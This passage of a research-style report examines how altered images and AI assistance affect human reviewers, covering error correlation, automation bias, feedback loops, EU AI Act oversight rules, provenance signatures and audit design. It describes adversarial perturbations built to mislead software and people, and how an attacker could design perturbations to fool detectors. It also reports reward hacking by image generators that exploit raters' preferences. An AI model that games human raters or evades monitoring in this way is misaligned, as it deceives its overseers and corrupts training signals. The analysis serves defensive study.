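where ρ is the correlation between the software's errors and the person's. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, use the same formula for errors of any kind. It follows from the definition of correlation: ρ is the amount by which the joint misses exceed pq, divided by the product of the two standard deviations, √(p(1−p)) and √(q(1−q)).

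If each check misses 10% of harmful images, the square root comes to 0.09.

| Correlation of errors (ρ) | Harmful images that both miss | Share of the software's misses that the person also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 37% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

Errors can be correlated even if neither check influences the other, because some images are hard for both. Suppose that one harmful image in ten is hard, and that each check misses 55% of the hard ones and 5% of the rest. Each check then misses 10% of harmful images overall. Even if their errors are unrelated within each group, 3.25% of all harmful images get past both, which corresponds to ρ = 0.25.

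A low value of ρ isn't always reassuring. If the software misses 30% of harmful images and the person misses 5%, ρ cannot go above about 0.35, because the images they both miss can't exceed the 5% that the person misses. At that maximum, the software misses every image that the person misses, so it adds nothing to the person's check.

The formula also leaves out false alarms. Blocking every image that either check flags lets through no more harmful images than using one check alone, but it blocks more harmless ones. If each check wrongly flags 5% of harmless images, and these errors are independent, the two together block nearly 10%.

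Two judgements are harder to combine when they must produce a single answer and both kinds of error count. Guo and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. They also tested their theory on data from people and classifiers sorting 1,200 pictures into 16 categories. Combining the answers stopped helping once the correlation between their errors passed about 0.2.

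### What an altered image does to the correlation

A perturbation that affects only the software raises p, but a person is still as likely to catch the image. If the perturbation also affects people, it adds human errors on the same images that the software gets wrong, which raises ρ.

The next table uses invented numbers to show how much. One harmful image in ten carries a perturbation that always fools the software. Each check independently misses 10% of the other harmful images.

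| Effect of the perturbation on the person | Perturbed images the person misses | All harmful images that both miss | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1.9% | 0 |
| Weak | 11.3% | 2.0% | 0.01 |
| Strong | 50% | 5.9% | 0.24 |

The weak effect is the shift of 0.07 standard deviations calculated earlier for the smallest perturbations in the side-by-side comparisons, assuming that the shift carries over fully to a reviewer's decision. Almost all of the increase in missed images in that row comes from fooling the software, which alone raises the share that both the software and the reviewer miss from 1% to 1.9%. A perturbation would have to affect people much more strongly to make the human check fail as well.

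The correlations that Veerabadran and colleagues found between people and a network are not a substitute for ρ, because they only show whether the same pictures bias both most strongly. If a perturbation pushed both towards the wrong answer by the same amount on every picture, this correlation would be zero because no picture would stand out. The order of the pictures, from most to least biasing, could also be identical for people and the network while the bias was too small to change any decision.

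Measuring ρ requires people and software to judge the same items, with correct answers known in advance. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) did this with 416 people and 3,957 items, but not with altered images. The tasks included recognising unsafe plans and deceptive answers from AI systems. Errors by groups of three people had a correlation of 0.41 with a model's errors, while two models' errors had a correlation of 0.60 with each other. The people and one of the models were both wrong on 22% of items, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were unrelated.

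A person was therefore a more independent check on a model than a second model was. However, Shi and colleagues chose tasks because models often get them wrong, so 0.41 is no better an estimate for a working image reviewer than the perception results are.

### When the software misleads the reviewer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. An attacker can use this bias to influence a reviewer indirectly, even with a perturbation that doesn't affect human vision. The perturbation makes the software give a wrong answer, the reviewer sees that answer beside the image, and the answer changes the reviewer's decision.

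In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues tested how often wrong answers from an AI program change experts' judgements. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. At least two weeks later, the experts judged the same images again with the program's estimates shown. In each round, they had a time limit for half of the images.

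The program improved the experts' estimates overall. But in 38 of the 560 assisted readings (about 7%), an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing an inaccurate estimate from the program. The 560 include readings where the program was right or the expert was already wrong, so the rate must be higher than 7% among the readings where this error was possible.

Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. In a statistical model of the answers, the program's estimate had nearly as much influence as the expert's own first estimate, and its influence grew under time pressure. More experienced experts relied on the program less. The images were unaltered, so the program's influence came from its wrong estimates and not from anything hidden in the pictures.

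An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues was closer to an attack because it used deliberately wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions supposedly from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

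| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Part of each gap may come from correct suggestions helping the radiologists, since the comparison is not with unaided reading. But the correlation of errors doesn't depend on whether the software helps when it is right or harms when it is wrong. If software were wrong about one mammogram in ten, these figures would imply an error correlation (ρ) of about 0.27 for the very experienced radiologists and 0.41 for the inexperienced ones. An error here is a wrong rating in either direction, so it isn't always a missed cancer.

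Other experiments also found the largest effects among beginners. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. On scans where the software raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called 23.3% unremarkable with the software and 63.3% without it. Very experienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable either way. Each figure comes from only 30 readings. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong feedback lowered readers' accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students.

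Overall accuracy can hide a difference in how often people catch a model's errors. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, people without help were right on 36.7% of the items that one model got wrong. When people could see three candidate answers from an AI system, they were right on 20.6% of those items. Their accuracy on all items was almost the same, at 62.5% without help and 61.7% with it, because people with help did better where the model was right. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison does not establish that the assistance caused the difference.

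People don't always defer to software. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, when the first reading was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high if the first reader was AI rather than a person. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials, and US military cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker automation bias, or none, in studies where experts did tasks from their own work.

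The size of the effect therefore depends on the job, and the 80% error rate among inexperienced mammogram readers is probably close to a worst case. An attacker would also need the software to show the reviewer a wrong answer. The German screening software shows its answer when it tags an examination "normal" in the worklist. A reviewer who sees no machine output can't have this form of automation bias, but may still be less careful if they know that software has already checked the image.

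People can also become too confident when the two checks agree. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls this correlation neglect: a person treats a machine's agreement as independent confirmation, although both relied on much of the same evidence. Suppose that one image in 100 is harmful, each check misses 10% of the harmful ones, and neither raises false alarms. If their errors are unrelated, about one in 10,000 of the images that both approve is harmful. If the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.3, about one in 2,700 is harmful, so a manager who assumed unrelated errors would underestimate the risk almost fourfold.

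In a mathematical model in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), weak software can make a person less accurate than they would be alone if they ignore how much its information overlaps with their own. The greater the overlap, the better the software has to be to help.

### When reviewers' decisions become training data

When an institution trains its software on reviewers' decisions, as Meta does, a reviewer's mistake can affect later decisions. If the software passes a harmful image and a moderator agrees, the image may enter the training data as an example of something harmless. The next version is then trained on the error, and an audit that treats moderators' decisions as correct will count the software's decision as correct too.

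The number of harmful images wrongly labeled "harmless" depends on how strongly the software's errors correlate with the reviewer's. If each would miss 10% of 10,000 harmful images, the software passes 1,000. A person who reviews those 1,000 will label 100 of them "harmless" if the errors are unrelated, but 370 if the correlation (ρ) is 0.3. Automation bias adds to the problem because reviewers who defer to the software repeat its mistakes in labels that appear to be human judgments.

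The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort. An institution that lets reviewers approve a label with one click but requires several clicks to correct it may therefore collect worse training data than its reviewers could provide.

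Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed how a small bias can grow as it passes from people to a network and back. Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. They answered "sad" 53% of the time, although exactly half of the groups were sadder. A network trained on their 5,000 answers classified 65% of new groups as sad.

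New participants then judged groups of faces, saw the network's answer after each one and could change their own. Before seeing any of the network's answers, they had said "sad" 49.9% of the time. By the last block of trials, they had learned the bias and said "sad" 61.4% of the time even before seeing the network's answer for each group. When Glickman and Sharot put people in the network's place, the bias did not grow in this way.

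The network amplified the bias because the labels were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot gave it accurate labels with 3% switched to "sad", its bias stayed at 3%. When they gave it random labels, 53% of them "sad", it classified every picture as "sad". If nothing in the pictures predicts the labels, always choosing the more common label gives the most matches.

By the same reasoning, software trained on moderators' decisions would be most likely to amplify a bias on borderline pictures, where moderators often disagree. On clear violations, consistent labels would limit this effect. For the software to amplify a bias caused by a perturbation, the perturbation would have to appear on many training pictures and leave a pattern that the network could learn. Glickman and Sharot used unaltered faces, so their experiment supports the idea of a feedback loop but doesn't show that anyone could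 start one with perturbations.

### Image generators that learn to please raters

A similar problem can occur with synthetic images when nobody intends to manipulate anyone. Developers show people pairs of images and ask which they prefer, then train a model to give each image a score that predicts these votes. In the usual version,

chance that people prefer image A to image B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)),

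so an advantage of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the vote. The developers then adjust the image generator to produce images with higher scores. An attacker uses much the same process to find a perturbation, except that the target is a prediction of human approval.

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines reward hacking as improving an imperfect measure at the expense of the real goal. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) describes a generator, tuned to a human-preference score, that produced an image that looked good but got details and structure from the prompt wrong. If raters choose the more attractive picture without checking these, training won't penalize the generator for getting them wrong. The generator then exploits a weakness in how people judge images, although no one intended this.

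A human reviewer would notice some reward hacking. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) describes cases where scores rise while people judge the images to be worse. In these cases, the generator has exploited mistakes in the scoring model. It is more worrying when the model's errors are correlated with the reviewer's, so that a misleading image both scores well and convinces the reviewer. A good test would compare raters' quick votes with careful judgements of the same images. If people changed their minds after checking the details, that would be much stronger evidence that the generator had exploited them.

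Developers already treat human votes with some caution. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a scoring model trained on about 5 million pairwise votes on images from more than 100 generators. The developers first removed votes from careless raters. They also varied the brightness, contrast and colour of the training images and added noise, so that the score would depend less on these superficial features. Because the score did not explicitly measure whether an image followed the request, they added separate scores for requested and unwanted content, and a penalty for the kinds of reward hacking they had observed.

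### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks for

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This legal category includes some biometric systems and some AI in regulated products. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias.

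The awareness requirement addresses cases where an image causes the software to make an error and the reviewer accepts the result. But Article 14 sets no limit on how often reviewers may accept wrong outputs, and it doesn't mention images that mislead the reviewer directly. A provider could warn reviewers about automation bias without measuring whether they still catch the software's errors.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people, usually at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing them with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

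The European Commission's *Biometrics* page gives an example of remote identification: comparing stadium camera footage with a database after an incident. Confirming that a person is who they claim to be does not count as remote identification, so the two-person rule would not cover an ordinary passport check, where face morphs are a threat. The Commission also says that scanning posts for illegal content is not biometric categorisation, so a tool that does this would not be high-risk on that ground.

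None of these requirements applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), signed in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including remote biometric identification. For high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, which include medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Most systems in use by the relevant date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The delay is partly due to missing technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* briefing, updated in October 2026, reports that only one, on quality management, had been published.

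Once the two-person rule applies, its value can be calculated with the same formula, with the second person in place of the software. In the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues, untrained people accepted 21% of the false matches that face recognition software made at a high security setting. Two such people would both accept about 4% of the false matches if their errors were unrelated, and about 9% if their errors had a correlation of 0.3. Some correlation is likely even if they work separately, because both would be looking at the same two similar faces.

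## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

The most reliable defences give the reviewer evidence from outside the image, such as a signature from the camera, an earlier scan or a second photograph. Asking people to look harder may help against some weak perturbations but does little against a well-made content edit. Most tests of technical defences measure only whether they help software, not whether they improve people's decisions.

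### Giving reviewers more time

More time should help most against perturbations like those in the 2018 experiment, which mainly affected quick answers. It helps less against later perturbations, whose effects appeared without a time limit or held steady up to 800 milliseconds. It helps even less against content edits, since radiologists accepted fabricated lung cancers as real after spending about ten minutes on each scan.

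Spending ten more seconds on each of a million pictures would take about 2,800 hours, more than a year and a half of full-time work for one moderator. A platform could avoid most of this extra work by giving more time only to borderline pictures, since a weak bias hardly affects decisions about clear violations.

### Changing the image before review

An institution can blur, shrink or recompress every image to try to destroy any perturbation. Shrinking replaces each small block of pixels with its average. Averaging the 16 values in a 4-by-4 block cuts independent random noise to a quarter of its strength and cancels a pattern that alternates between lighter and darker from one pixel to the next. But a pattern that stays the same across several blocks survives almost intact.

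Blurring, resizing or recompressing an image works best against the fine-grained perturbations that fool ordinary networks and barely affect people. Perturbations that do affect people are harder to remove. Elsayed and colleagues designed theirs through a blurring layer, and Veerabadran and colleagues randomly shrank, rotated and shifted the picture while designing theirs, so both sets should partly survive similar treatment. Perturbations designed with robust models tend to change outlines, which remain visible in a smaller picture. No published experiment seems to have tested whether blurring, resizing or recompression reduces a perturbation's effect on people.

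Blurring images removes detail. A hospital that blurred every mammogram would probably miss more of the cancers that appear as tiny specks of calcium, and nobody has documented the attack that the blurring would be meant to prevent. Greyscale viewing loses less detail, but it weakens only alterations that depend on colour.

Another defence, called feature squeezing, alters only a copy of the image, so the reviewer loses no detail. The software classifies both the original and the altered copy, which might be blurred, and alerts a reviewer if the results differ. This protects the software from some perturbations, but an attacker who knows about the blurring can design a perturbation that survives it.

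To counter presentation edits, an image editor can even out the irrelevant differences between two pictures before anyone chooses between them. In the test by Cherep and colleagues, this weakened the preferences of people and AI models but did not remove them. For the models, three rounds of this worked better than one.

Redrawing photographs to make them neutral might suit a shopping site, but it would be a poor choice for anyone who treats images as evidence. The redrawing may also remove a scratch or stain that the buyer ought to see. Redrawing a medical scan this way would be especially reckless.

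### A second reader or a second view

A second reader is most useful when mistakes come from tiredness or inattention, because another person is unlikely to misread the same image. When the image is misleading, the second reader will often make the same mistake. In the lung scan experiment, for example, a colleague would nearly always have confirmed a tumour that had been added to the scan.

The strongest perturbations made about 90% of answers wrong, so two readers would both be wrong about 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) even if their errors were unrelated. The weakest perturbations caused so few errors that a second reader would mostly catch ordinary mistakes.

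A second view of the subject is usually a better defence, because an attacker then has to alter two images consistently. It might be last year's scan, another angle or a new photograph from a different device, and it helps against both content edits and perturbations. The best evidence comes from face morphs, where a second, genuine photograph made detection software much more consistent but helped professionals only slightly.

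Having a second person read every image doubles the reading work. A second CT scan exposes the patient to more radiation and may delay treatment, so it makes most sense before surgery or another irreversible step. The repeat should use a different scanner if possible, because someone who can alter images from the first scanner may also be able to alter a repeat made on it.

### Software that looks for alterations

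Software can detect many perturbations that people would not notice, at least when it has been trained on similar ones. In *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023) attacked three cancer classifiers with perturbations capped at 0.4% of the brightness range, about one level on the scale from 0 to 255. The mammogram classifier's accuracy fell from 76% to 24%. The team then trained separate networks to tell clean images from perturbed ones. The best of these correctly classified 100% of CT and mammogram images and 90% of MRI images, in tests where half the images were perturbed. A simpler method was correct for only 67% of mammograms.

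The detectors did worse on smaller perturbations, although these also did less damage to the classifiers. The classifier could instead be trained to resist perturbations, but combining this robust training with detection did not always help. On a mixture of clean and perturbed mammograms, the classifier got 76% right when the detector screened out suspicious images, 67% with robust training alone and 70% with both. On MRI scans, robust training alone did best.

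These results provide little evidence about how to protect people, because no doctors took part and the perturbations came from ordinary networks, a kind that seldom misleads human viewers. Perturbations that do mislead people are usually larger and so may be easier to detect, but nobody seems to have checked this for medical images. An attacker with a copy of the detector could also design a perturbation to fool both it and the classifier.

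General-purpose AI models were unreliable at detecting synthetic X-rays in the study that RSNA described in March 2026. Four models from OpenAI, Google and Meta scored between 57% and 85% on the X-rays from ChatGPT, and between 52% and 89% on the chest X-rays from RoentGen, where the radiologists scored between 62% and 78%. GPT-4o missed some of the ChatGPT fakes, although it had made them. Newer models may detect fakes better, but newer image generators may also make fakes that are harder to detect.

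False alarms are the main drawback of detection. If a hospital takes 200,000 images a year and the detector wrongly flags 1% of the genuine ones, staff have to investigate about 2,000. That workload might be acceptable for an insurer, which already investigates suspicious claims and can't control how the images were made.

### Warning and training people

Warnings and training have had mixed results. The warned radiologists still misdiagnosed most of the altered lung scans, and only one of the five breast radiologists clearly improved with training. Both measures can also make people distrust genuine images, so the main drawback, besides the time training takes, may be unnecessary follow-up.

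Training might work better when people already know the subject well. In the synthetic X-ray study, specialists in bones and joints were more accurate than other radiologists, and the researchers have since published a teaching set of fakes with quizzes. But the signs they describe, such as bones that look too smooth, will be less useful if generators stop producing them. Small perturbations have no comparable sign to teach, and no study seems to have tested whether warning people about them reduces the bias.

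### What a signature can prove

A digital signature made at capture exposes later changes without anyone having to spot them. To make it, the camera or scanner calculates a hash, a short string of digits that depends on every value in the file. Changing one pixel changes the hash completely. With a common method that produces 256 binary digits, the chance that an altered file has the same hash as the original is about 1 in 10⁷⁷.

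The device then signs the hash with a private key, a secret number that should never leave the device. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature came from that device. They can also recalculate the hash from the file they received. If it doesn't match the signed one, somebody has changed the file or it has become corrupted. A certificate signed by a trusted organisation links the public key to the device's maker or owner.

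The check detects every kind of alteration made after signing equally well, from a brightness change of a single level to the removal of a tumour. An institution therefore doesn't need to know whether the alteration would have affected anyone. But the check can't restore the original image, so somebody still has to find an untouched copy or take the picture again.

### Signatures for medical scans

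Hospitals store and exchange scans in a standard format called DICOM, which lets files carry digital signatures. Each signature lists the parts of the file it covers, and choosing those parts involves a compromise. If the signature covers the patient's name, correcting a spelling mistake will break it. If it covers only the image, someone could attach a genuine, signed scan to the wrong patient's record.

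An attacker who alters a scan can also delete its signature, so that it looks like a scan from an older machine that doesn't sign its images. The defence therefore works only if the hospital's software flags missing signatures as well as invalid ones, which will cause constant false alarms until all the scanners sign their images. The hospital also has to protect the signing keys and re-sign scans after legitimate processing.

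Mirsky and colleagues wrote in 2019 that they had not seen a hospital use signing, although some suppliers offered it. There seems to be no reliable figure for how many hospitals use it in 2026. In its March press release, RSNA lists signatures added at capture and invisible watermarks as recommended solutions, which suggests that they are not yet routine.

A signature doesn't protect against anything that goes wrong before signing. In the MRI attack described earlier, if the scanner signed only the finished image, the signature would be valid even though the image was false.

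### Signatures for photographs

For ordinary photographs, the main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a non-profit body hosted by the Linux Foundation. Its provenance records are called Content Credentials. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) explains that a supporting camera or program attaches a signed record to the file, and later programs can add edits such as cropping, resizing or the use of AI. Someone who checks a photograph will get one of three results:

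- "Trusted" means that the record is intact and the signer is on C2PA's list of trusted signers.
- "Valid" means that the record is intact, but the signer may not be on the list.
- "No Content Credentials found" means that the photograph never had a record or has lost it.

The difference between "trusted" and "valid" matters because forgers can sign their own forgeries. Their signature shows only that nobody has changed the forgery since they signed it.

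Many photographs lose their record by accident, when someone takes a screenshot or saves the picture with a program that discards such data. C2PA therefore recommends two backups, a watermark and a fingerprint. A watermark is a hidden pattern in the pixels that can survive a screenshot, but it holds little data and attackers can sometimes remove or fake it. A fingerprint is a number calculated from the picture's content, which a database can match to a stored record, though not with certainty. Microsoft researchers compare the three approaches in their review *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026).

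The number of photographs that carry a record is hard to estimate. In February 2026, C2PA (2026) wrote that thousands of organisations implement or contribute to the standard. By mid-May, only 54 products from 31 companies had passed its formal tests, which began in June 2025. More than 120 other companies had expressed interest. Leica, Nikon, Sony and Fujifilm had all begun adding support to cameras by 2024, according to PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025). Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones added records only to pictures edited with AI, so ordinary photographs had no proof of their origin.

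Most viewers never see the provenance records that exist. LinkedIn and YouTube display them, but Fstoppers' *What Is Truth in a Post-Photography World?* reports that in April 2026 Instagram and X showed viewers no verifiable provenance, even when the photographer's camera had signed the picture. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July.

With such low coverage, a missing record is almost no evidence that a photograph is fake. If 5% of genuine photographs carry a record and no fakes do, a missing record multiplies the odds that a photograph is fake by only 1 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05. If 95% of genuine photographs carried one, a missing record would multiply the odds by 20. A hospital that buys all its own scanners can reach such high coverage much sooner than a platform that receives pictures from phones all over the world.

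Apple introduced a different system, Reference Image mode, in September 2026. It signs the pixel data at the sensor of an iPhone 18 Pro, and Apple's cloud service then develops the picture and adds Apple's signature (InfoQ, *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor*, 2026). The mode is optional and works only with the main camera (The News International, *Apple says iPhone 18 Pro's camera beats Android security*, 2026). Google's Pixel phones already used C2PA. Sam Gregory of WITNESS, a human rights organisation that began building tools for trustworthy photographs about 15 years ago, welcomed Apple's feature but saw unanswered questions (Gregory, in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, 2026).

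Signing systems can also have faults. The encyclopedia article *Content Credentials* reports that Nikon revoked its certificates after a flaw allowed altered images to carry a valid signature. Revoking certificates is the right response, but it casts doubt on genuine photographs signed with them.

### Staged scenes and photographs of screens

A signature cannot show that a scene was genuine. A camera will correctly sign a photograph of a staged car crash. Developers discussing Apple's system raised the possibility of photographing a screen, which would put a genuine camera's signature on a picture of a fake. A hospital scanner will sign the scan of a healthy person who has taken a patient's place.

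To catch these frauds, the institution has to check what was in front of the device. A hospital can confirm the patient's identity, and an insurer can send someone to inspect the car. A signature may still help investigators by reliably identifying the device and the time the image was taken.

No study discussed here tested whether reviewers make better decisions when they can see a provenance record. The technical check of that record doesn't depend on human perception, but its result is useful only if somebody understands and acts on it. C2PA advises websites to explain its symbol in plain language because most people won't know it.

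### Taking the passport photograph in the office

A passport office can prevent most morph fraud by taking the applicant's photograph itself, which is called live capture. This works better than teaching officials to spot morphs because the applicant never has a file to edit. It doesn't stop a corrupt employee from changing the file afterwards, or prevent fraud by an applicant who already looks very much like somebody else.

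Photographing applicants at the passport office requires cameras and appointments, and applicants lose the convenience of applying from home. As a compromise, Germany has required since May 2025 that applicants be photographed either at the office or by an approved provider that sends the picture to the authorities electronically. Existing passports will remain a weakness for years, since many adults' passports are valid for ten.

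### What the EU requires companies to label

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide image generators to mark the output in a form that software can read, and to make available a way to detect the mark. Organisations and people who use AI professionally must put a visible or audible label on deepfakes. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* says the audience must receive this label no later than when they first see the deepfake. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

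These duties began on 2 August 2026. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). Rules that require different companies' watermark detectors to work together will follow on 2 February 2027, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*. Companies can show that they comply by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which includes an optional EU icon for deepfakes.

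Whether an image must be marked depends on how it was altered. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not legally binding, cover synthetic images and edits that change the meaning by adding, removing or replacing objects or people. They exempt minor changes to colour, light or framing, but not extreme changes that alter the picture's message. A small perturbation would probably be exempt as too minor, even though it is meant to mislead.

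Article 50 is therefore mainly useful against fakes made with ordinary commercial tools. A criminal can use a tool that adds no mark, and the Act doesn't cover people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Platforms that only distribute other people's pictures don't have to label them, although the Commission encourages platforms to preserve existing marks. The rules might make an unmarked fake more convincing to people who expect every fake to have a label. Labels may also do little to protect viewers, since the one in the false memory experiment did not prevent errors.

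### How many test images does an audit need?

An institution can test its reviewers by mixing images with known answers into their normal work. Airports do something similar, using software that adds images of weapons to luggage X-rays. A useful audit would include both altered and genuine images, to measure misses and false alarms. Reviewers would see the detection software's answer whenever they normally do. Recording that answer would let the institution measure how often the reviewer and the software are both wrong about the same image.

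The difficulty is that a small bias takes a very large audit to detect. Suppose that an unbiased reviewer would choose each of two answers half the time, and that a perturbation raises the rate for one of them to 52%. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the shift (the power of the test) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no shift. For a standard two-sided test, the number of independent answers required is

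[1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.52 × 0.48)]² ÷ (0.52 − 0.50)² ≈ 4,900.

Here 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. The number is so large because halving the shift quadruples the size of the audit.

With only 100 answers, chance alone would typically move the result by about 5 percentage points, more than twice the shift the auditor is looking for. The audit would detect the bias only about 7% of the time, hardly more often than it would raise a false alarm. Larger problems need far fewer answers:

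| Change the auditor wants to detect | Independent answers needed |
|---|---|
| A choice rises from 50% to 52% | 4,900 |
| A choice rises from 50% to 55% | 780 |
| A choice rises from 50% to 60% | 190 |
| Missed alterations rise from 10% to 20% | 90 |

These figures assume that the auditor knows the normal rate. Otherwise, the audit also needs control images, such as the same pictures with the perturbation flipped. Detecting a difference between 50% and 52% then takes about 9,800 answers for each version, or nearly 20,000 in total.

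Repeated answers from the same people push the number higher because they are not independent. One reviewer may habitually prefer the left-hand picture, and another may be unusually sensitive to the perturbation. If each person gives m answers, and any two answers from the same person have a correlation of r, the auditor must multiply the total by

1 + (m − 1) × r.

With 100 answers per person and a correlation of only 0.05 between them, the audit needs 5.95 times as many answers, or about 29,000 from some 290 reviewers instead of 4,900 from 49. Asking the original 49 people more questions would not solve the problem, because their answers would never be equivalent to more than about 980 independent ones (49 ÷ 0.05). Showing everyone the same few pictures causes a similar problem, so the auditor also needs many different pictures.

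Having each reviewer judge both perturbed and control images would cancel out fixed habits, such as a preference for the left, but not differences in how sensitive reviewers are to the perturbation.

Moderators would need about 80 hours to give 29,000 answers at ten seconds each, which a large platform could easily spare. Radiologists, at ten minutes per CT scan, would need more than 4,800 hours. A hospital could realistically test for large failures, such as missing a fifth of altered scans, but not for a two-point bias. Either institution must remove the test images afterwards, so that no doctor acts on a fictional scan and no test image enters the software's training data by mistake.

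### What a hospital should do first

A hospital should first protect scans between the scanner and the radiologist's screen by encrypting its internal network, having scanners sign their images, and making the viewing software flag broken or missing signatures. These measures guard against content edits, the best-demonstrated threat to radiologists, and against perturbations. They take almost none of the radiologists' time, though replacing old scanners may be expensive. A hospital that can't replace them yet can still encrypt the network and limit who has access to stored scans.

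The next priority is to get independent evidence before treatment. Radiologists should compare each scan with earlier ones where they exist, and doctors should confirm a surprising result with a biopsy or a new scan before surgery. These checks also catch mix-ups and ordinary misreadings, so the hospital benefits even if nobody attacks it.

After that, the hospital could have radiologists record a first opinion before they see the software's answer, at least for a sample of cases. A small audit using scans with tumours added or removed would show whether the protections work. Detection software is more useful for images that arrive from outside without a signature. General training and longer reading times should come last, and the hospital shouldn't blur scans.

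### What a platform should do first

Platforms should first check the pictures that their software passes without human review, by sending a random sample of them to moderators. Better human review can't catch an altered picture that no person sees. If one passed picture in 1,000 breaks the rules, a sample of 10,000 would contain about ten violations, which is enough to reveal a serious problem but not to measure it precisely. Platforms could also compare the software's outputs for an original and a blurred copy at little extra cost.

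The platform should then give borderline pictures more time and a second moderator who doesn't know the first one's decision. This would also catch ordinary mistakes. Next, the platform should run large audits, since it has enough reviewers and pictures to do so.

Preserving provenance records and AI marks is inexpensive but should come after these steps. They can help people judge whether a news photograph is genuine, but they seldom settle whether a picture is allowed, because a genuine photograph can still be illegal and a synthetic one may be harmless. The European Commission's guidelines say that a label should not influence decisions on whether content is illegal.
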